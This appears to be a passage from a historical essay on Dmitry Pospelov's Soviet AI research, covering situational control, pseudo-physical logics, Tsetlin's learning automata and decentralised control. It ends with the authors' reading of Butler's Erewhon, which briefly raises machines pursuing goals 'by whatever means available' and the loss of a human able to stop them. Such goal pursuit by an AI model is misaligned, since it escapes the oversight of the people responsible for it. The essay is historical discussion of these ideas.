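The controllers in this port would say that the tug is quite close to the berth, not that it is 340 metres away, and they would reason from that. Pospelov developed pseudo-physical logics for such everyday judgments about space, time and cause. In a 1987 article in English, which Kirtchik quotes, he called them part of "a new approach to modelling human reasoning and decision-making" about objects in a physical environment. The distance scale she reports has the values "very far", "quite far", "neither far nor close" and "very close", along with the comparison "closer than".

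If a tug is very close to a lighthouse, and the lighthouse is very far from berth 3, most people would conclude without measuring that the tug is far from berth 3. Unlike ordinary deductions, such inferences become less reliable when they are chained. If A is very close to B and B is very close to C, then A is probably close to C, but repeating this step a thousand times would lead to the false conclusion that Leningrad is close to Vladivostok. A usable logic must therefore weaken the conclusion as the chain grows. It must also account for context, because a distance that is close for a ship is far for a docker carrying a sack.

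Lotfi Zadeh, an American mathematician born in Soviet Azerbaijan, had developed a way to attach numbers to such words. In his fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. If "the tug is close" is true to degree 0.8 and "the tug will soon be free" to degree 0.6, then in Zadeh's basic version the two together are true to the smaller degree, 0.6, and the program can compare this tug with others. Kirtchik describes Pospelov as working in dialogue with Zadeh. Their contributions complement each other because fuzzy logic provides a general arithmetic for vague statements, while a pseudo-physical logic describes which conclusions about space or time people actually draw.

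Both leave a good deal to the designer, who has to decide that 340 metres is "close" to degree 0.8 and write the rules for near and far, before and after, and cause and effect. Common sense may need a great many such rules.

### What exactly escapes formalisation

An obvious objection is that semiotic models may not go beyond formal systems. Engineers meant to run them on computers, as programs, and the rules for changing the axioms are also rules. We can put all eight sets into one larger formal system, whose symbols describe the state of the smaller one and whose rules of inference include the rules of change. If the rules of change are fixed, the whole semiotic model can be described as a formal system. If they are not fixed, either people change them by hand or the model needs further rules for changing them, and the same objection applies to those rules.

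Pospelov cannot use semiotic models to show that thinking cannot be formalised, because a semiotic model that captured human reasoning would show that it can be. He can still make the narrower claim that thinking does not reduce to deduction from fixed axioms.

The method does not make the task formal either. Writing the rules does not make the purpose of a city any clearer, and the person in charge still decides what counts as a good result. Situational control only lets the designer record that person's judgments case by case, without first turning them into a single number. This is useful, but it leaves the system with no independent way to check whether the judgments are good.

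The part of the argument about fixed descriptions holds up. No list of facts that designers draw up in advance will stay adequate for a port that people keep rebuilding, so a control system must be able to revise its own vocabulary. The larger formal system in the objection can do this only because someone has built in the means of revision. But the invented port, with its twenty facts, shows that revising a vocabulary is much harder than replacing an axiom. If a strike begins and none of the twenty facts mentions strikes, the Classifier will put the situation in the wrong class without flagging a problem. Even a model with a rule for adding new symbols may have no way to detect that one is missing.

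### What became of the method

The record of applications is thin. Kirtchik mentions some applications, "or at least real-world experiments", in organisational management, industry and medical diagnostics, and judges the Soviet programme much more speculative than its American counterparts. A related project of the 1980s, Germogen Pospelov's Granite, was supposed to join the separate computer systems of Soviet factories and planning bodies into one network, with an interface that used verbal descriptions as well as numbers. The project reached the pilot stage. Neither Kirtchik nor Kalmykov and Malyshev give performance figures for any of this work, so readers can't tell from their accounts whether a port or factory under situational control did better than one without it.

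Later users adopted the name "situational control" more than the procedure. Ukrainian institutions have set up "situation centres" for managers, but Kalmykov notes that decisions there rest on expert opinion, and he calls the automatic procedure of the 1986 book hypothetical. Malyshev found in 2017 that the theory had hardly developed since the book appeared and that the concept was still rather "foggy". A reference work he quotes defines situational control as little more than dealing with problems as they arise.

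### The statisticians outside

The Classifier needed a way to learn classes from examples, and other Soviet scientists were working on that problem. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, later famous for their theory of statistical learning, worked at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, as did a rival group under Mark Aizerman. According to Kirtchik, none of them belonged to the Academy's AI bodies or took part in the international AI congresses held in the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Their work came under "adaptive systems" and "bionics", which had a separate section in the Council for Cybernetics. Her conference abstract, *Les vues soviétiques de l'intelligence artificielle*, presents situational control as defined partly by its opposition to a purely statistical or mathematical approach. Germogen Pospelov headed the AI bodies, so the exclusion was not necessarily Dmitry Pospelov's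 decision.

The invented port shows what the AI school was missing. Suppose the controllers send a ship to the anchorage whenever certain of the twenty facts are true and certain others are false, and ignore the rest. A rule can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. By a standard theorem of learning theory, 500 past cases, drawn at random, are enough to choose among them without any explanation from the controllers. With 95% confidence, any rule of this form that fits all 500 will be wrong in fewer than 5% of new cases. (The figure of 500 comes from adding the natural logarithms of 3²⁰ and 20, then dividing by 0.05.)

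Kalmykov objects that pattern-recognition methods such as Aizerman's treat the features of a situation as statistically independent, when everything in a large system is connected. The objection applies to some simple methods but not in general. The theorem just described doesn't assume independence, and modern networks work well largely because they learn how features depend on one another. Pospelov's own reasons are a stronger argument against statistical methods. The theorem requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones, and a port that keeps changing violates this condition. A unique object may also provide too few cases to learn from.

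Developers have since got around the shortage of cases by training one model on an enormous amount of text and images about other subjects. These models can usually answer everyday questions about what is near or far and what happens first.

This is strong evidence against the idea that engineers must write out a logic of near and far by hand. It does not support the formal methods that Pospelov attacked, since nobody gave the models axioms of common sense. A port would still have to find out how often a model gets easy questions wrong, because being usually right is not enough for a controller.

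Kirtchik concludes from Pospelov's later books that an artificial intelligence would have to absorb the human world of culture and meaning. Pospelov tried to represent that world in machines by using scholars' analyses of fairy tales and masks. Today's models learn from the tales themselves, using statistical methods that descend partly from work the Soviet AI councils left out.

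## What Pospelov expected of machine intelligence

Soviet researchers changed the name of what they were building at about the time the Academy gave AI its own council. Kirtchik describes a shift after 1987 from AI as a means of control towards the design of "intelligent systems", a general information technology no longer tied to cybernetics. The new term let engineers avoid the question of whether their machines thought, because an intelligent system only has to do something for which people need intelligence, such as drawing up a timetable. This suited a field whose chief advocate denied that AI existed. But somebody still has to decide which tasks need intelligence, and people tend to stop counting a task as one of them once machines can do it, as they did with arithmetic.

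Pospelov probably treated "intelligent systems" and "artificial intelligence systems" as interchangeable terms. He titled a 1980 paper "Pseudo-physical logics in intelligent systems" and a 1998 paper "Pseudo-physical logics in artificial intelligence systems". He also led an association for artificial intelligence.

Pospelov set out where he thought research was heading in *Ten Hot Topics in AI Studies*, a 1996 article that a Russian AI journal reprinted in his memory in 2019. The English summary of Kobrinsky's article on Pospelov credits him with identifying the field's "growth points" but does not list them. His papers from 1997 and 1998 show that he was interested in multi-agent systems, in which several programs work on a problem together. In an earlier argument, which begins with an orchestra, he gave his reasons for thinking machines would have to work this way.

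### Playing without a conductor

On 13 February 1922 an orchestra in Moscow performed Beethoven's Third Symphony and a violin concerto without a conductor. The strings sat in a closed circle around the wind players, some with their backs to the audience, so that all the musicians could see one another. According to Chater's *A renaissance of conductorless orchestras reveals the limits of traditional leadership* (2016), the founders removed the conductor for egalitarian reasons.

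Varshavsky and Pospelov (1988) used an orchestra without a conductor as a model for technology in *Puppets Without Strings*, the English edition of their popular book *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor* (1984). They argued that as technical systems grow, their parts will have to coordinate by reacting to one another and to local conditions. Much of the book draws on the ideas of the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin, with whom Viktor Varshavsky had worked.

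Varshavsky and Pospelov's main example is the telephone network. The world network had no overall designer, unlike the first American exchange, which opened in 1878. It grew as companies with their own goals joined their lines together. No headquarters could negotiate every call. Instead, the companies pay one another according to how much traffic they handle and how well, so each has a reason to keep the others' calls moving. They concluded that when a system has evolved in this way, attempts to run it from a single centre inevitably fail.

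They also argued that a centre would receive more information than it could process in time. They wrote that a weather expert had complained he could forecast tomorrow's weather perfectly but would need a month to do it. This argument is weaker today because weather services process satellite data centrally several times a day. Their argument about reliability remains more convincing. In a network with ten billion connections something is always broken, and a local exchange can route calls around a fault before a distant centre receives a report of it.

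The orchestra is a weaker example than the telephone network, because every player had Beethoven's score, which is a very detailed central plan. Varshavsky and Pospelov did accept a similar role for central agreements on technical standards and long-term development. They objected only to running the system from the centre day by day.

### How an automaton learns which way to turn

In a system without a central controller, each part has to learn for itself what works. Tsetlin showed in the 1960s that a very simple device can do this.

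Suppose a telephone exchange can send calls by two routes. On the first, 90% of calls fail, and on the second, 40% fail, but the exchange has no data on these rates. (Varshavsky and Pospelov use the same probabilities for a rat choosing between two passages with electric shocks.) An exchange that chose routes at random would lose 65% of its calls. One that had the data would always use the second route and lose 40%.

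Tsetlin's automaton needs only a counter, with four levels for example, to track its confidence in the current route. Each success raises the counter one level, up to the fourth, and each failure lowers it one level. If the automaton fails at level one, it switches to the other route and starts at level one again. On the bad route, it soon fails often enough to switch. On the better route, successes outnumber failures, so it stays mostly at the upper levels, and switching from the top level takes at least four failures.

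In the long run, the time the automaton spends on each route is proportional to (1 + r + r² + r³)/p, where p is the chance of failure and r is (1 − p)/p. This comes to about 1.25 for the first route and 20.3 for the second. The automaton therefore sends 94% of calls by the better route and loses 43% of all calls, which is close to the best possible result. Tsetlin showed that adding levels brings the losses arbitrarily close to the minimum, provided the better route fails no more than half the time.

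More levels are a handicap when conditions change. If the good route became bad and the bad one good, an automaton at the top of a hundred levels would need at least a hundred failures to switch routes. In computer experiments that Varshavsky and Pospelov report, the best number of levels depended on how fast conditions changed. One of them had proposed a more flexible automaton, which adjusts the probabilities in its rules after each reward or failure and gradually approaches the performance of the best fixed design.

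They also describe an experiment in which people faced the same kind of choice. Each subject sat alone with two buttons and earphones, and tried to produce as many clicks as possible. One button clicked 80% of the time and the other 20%. The subjects found the better button but kept going back to the other, so they heard a click on only 62% of presses. When the experimenters secretly swapped the buttons every 75 to 100 presses, the figure rose to 72%, about one percentage point below that of a Tsetlin automaton with the best number of levels.

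Varshavsky and Pospelov couldn't explain why people did better in the harder task. Perhaps the subjects kept checking whether the buttons had changed, which helped when they had but wasted presses when they hadn't. Whatever the reason, the experiment fits poorly with Pospelov's wish to model human reasoning, since a machine would have done better in the stable task by behaving differently from the people.

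Varshavsky and Pospelov use a market to illustrate how many such devices could work together. They imagine replacing each seller with a machine that starts at a high price, lowers it after every refusal and stops at a fixed minimum. The machines don't communicate with each other, but buyers compare stalls and refuse the more expensive ones, so each machine receives indirect information about the others' prices. Prices level out, and if supply matches demand, the machines sell nearly everything.

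### The goods wagons in the Urals

A market was a bold example for a Soviet popular book, and Varshavsky and Pospelov also used a bolder one about the state railways. They took it from Ljapunov, who had helped to write the 1955 defence of cybernetics. In this example, planners gather all the country's empty goods wagons in one enormous depot in the Urals and send them out whenever a station asks for some. Varshavsky and Pospelov thought this absurd and preferred a system of rewards and fines under which each part of the railway would serve the common goal by pursuing its own interest.

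Kirtchik points out that this way of thinking, applied to organisations, conflicted with the official ideology of a centralised state, and she calls the resulting picture of society potentially subversive. It had little direct effect on policy, and the AI school's concept of control played no direct part in the reforms when the idea of a "market mechanism" gained ground in the late 1980s.

Varshavsky and Pospelov still accepted some planning. In their examples, taxi drivers still work towards an annual plan set from above, and a car factory's management still matches the output of nuts to the output of bolts. A planner also has to set the rewards and fines, and can get them wrong. For instance, if the railway fined stations for late wagons, stations might send wagons out half empty.

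The authors admitted that a decentralised system adapts slowly, because no centre alerts its parts to coming changes. They suggested that engineers learn from the human body, whose organs largely run themselves in quiet times. In danger, a central alarm releases stress hormones that put every organ on alert without controlling exactly what each one does. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the claim that central control of an evolved system inevitably fails, and is more plausible than that claim.

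### The forecasts in 2026

Varshavsky and Pospelov's most accurate predictions were about computer networks. They described the ARPA network, which began in the United States in 1969, and argued that the worldwide network growing out of such projects could not have an operational control centre. Its parts would run themselves and exchange data under common standards. They reported that designers expected it to deliver library texts to readers' screens, and thought it might merge with television. All of this describes the internet fairly well. They also thought that parts of the network would specialise until they could no longer function alone. Many online services now depend in this way on a few companies' data centres, and stop working when one of those centres has a fault.

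They were wrong about taxis. They claimed that passengers wait longer if a dispatcher assigns each request to a driver than if the dispatcher announces it to all the drivers and lets them choose. Ride-hailing companies have since built their business on central assignment. A program tracks every car and offers each trip to a chosen driver, who can usually decline. In 1984 only the drivers knew exactly where they were, but now their phones report it continuously. The case for local control therefore depends on who has the information, and new technology can move that information to the centre. (The authors also thought it likely that airships would soon be back in the sky.)

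Varshavsky and Pospelov were half right about computer design, because they recognised that grids of identical cells were useful but did not foresee how much computing would come to rely on them. They called it "fruitless" to build computers out of large numbers of identical cells, because specialised parts had proved more efficient. Yet a chapter earlier they had praised grids of such cells for multiplying numbers. By their figures, n² + 1 cells can multiply two n-digit binary numbers in 4n − 1 steps, so 1,025 cells would need 127 steps for 32-digit numbers. Today, the processors that train AI models contain thousands of nearly identical arithmetic units, and some multiply numbers in grids of identical cells.

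Machine intelligence is a harder test of their view. So far, local coordination has been more useful for organising capable machines than for producing their abilities. Companies now run language models as agents, sometimes in large teams that divide up a job and exchange messages. These teams resemble the collectives in the book, but Tsetlin had assumed that complex behaviour comes from combining many simple acts, and each of these agents is highly capable on its own. Often one agent plans the work and hands out the pieces, much as a conductor would. The underlying model also acquired most of its abilities in training, when a central procedure adjusted billions of numbers to reduce a common measure of error.

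### How far ahead of his time

Kobrinsky and Averkin concluded in 2023 that modern AI confirms much of what Pospelov outlined. Kobrinsky is not a neutral judge. *Pospelov Readings 2022*, his report with Roizenzon on a conference for the ninetieth anniversary of Pospelov's birth, identifies Kobrinsky as chairman of the scientific council of the Russian AI association, the successor to the one Pospelov led.

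Pospelov's ideas about images provide some of the best support for Kobrinsky's verdict. According to Kobrinsky, Pospelov stressed the role of images in human decisions and wanted intelligent systems to relate texts to pictures through a general representation of knowledge. Many current models handle text and images together and connect them internally, though they learn most of these connections from examples rather than from designers. Kobrinsky's verdict holds for several of Pospelov's aims but far fewer of his methods.

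Kobrinsky also considers the gyromat well ahead of later multi-agent systems, and Tarasov calls Pospelov a forerunner of such systems, citing both the gyromat and the work on collective behaviour. The gyromat is a poor example because it is a single machine solving a problem by itself. The collectives of automata are a much better one, and Pospelov made the connection himself in a 1997 paper, "From an automata collective to multiagent systems". But he was one forerunner among several. The founding ideas were Tsetlin's, and Stefanuk (1971) had taken the subject to the international AI conference with *Collective Behaviour of Automata and the Problems of Stable Local Control* thirteen years before the book appeared.

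Tarasov calls psychonics a precursor of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can handle almost any intellectual task. Pospelov wanted to model the whole psyche, including feeling and will, and Tarasov says this "perfectly corresponds" to the idea of AGI.

The tribute is generous in calling Pospelov a precursor of AGI researchers. The developers of today's general models did not first have to model feeling or will. The ambition for generality also predates Pospelov's 1982 definition, as the name of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver shows. Like AGI researchers, Pospelov did not want to confine the field to one kind of task, but that is a weak reason to call him their precursor.

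### Serving the machines

Varshavsky and Pospelov came closest to the subject of danger when they discussed *Erewhon*, a novel by the English writer Samuel Butler. The people of Erewhon once had advanced machines, which needed so much care that they were becoming the machines' servants. A scientist used Darwin's theory to argue that the machines would soon conquer humans completely, so the people destroyed the machines and banned new ones.

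Varshavsky and Pospelov thought Butler was partly right. They quoted another Soviet author, R. K. Balandin, who wrote in 1978 that people must take account of their machines' needs, often at the expense of their own interests. But they believed nobody would give up the benefits of technology, and concluded that people needed better ways of controlling it, above all decentralised ones. They were warning about dependence on machines, and did not predict that machines would attack people or escape their control. They wrote the book together, so the warning can't be credited to Pospelov alone.

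They came nearer to present-day fears when they listed the achievement of a goal "by whatever means available" among the features Butler saw in the evolution of machines, and added that a machine's logic differs from a person's. They did not develop the point. Butler had also feared that people would become narrow specialists serving machines, and their answer was that a machine could replace the human controller as well. This would free the worker from the assembly line, but it would also remove someone who could stop it, which looks worse than narrow specialization to anyone worried about losing control of machines.

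Varshavsky and Pospelov discussed harm to people more directly in connection with robots, but as an engineering problem. A robot's eye and hand work largely by themselves, so its central controller needs a few general commands that suit any situation. As examples, they gave the laws of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which require a robot never to harm a human being, to obey people unless this would cause harm, and to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two duties. They thought the ban on harm was straightforward but the laws on obedience and self-protection needed more detail.

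The ban is surely the hardest of the three to carry out, because a robot has to recognise harm before it can avoid it, including harm that results indirectly from an innocent order. The authors acknowledged that general rules are difficult to write. They recalled a US Navy representative saying at an international conference on AI and robotics that the job was easy, since a new sailor needs only one rule: salute anything that moves and paint anything that doesn't. They told this as a joke, and added that nobody yet knew much about how to build such rules into a decentralised system.
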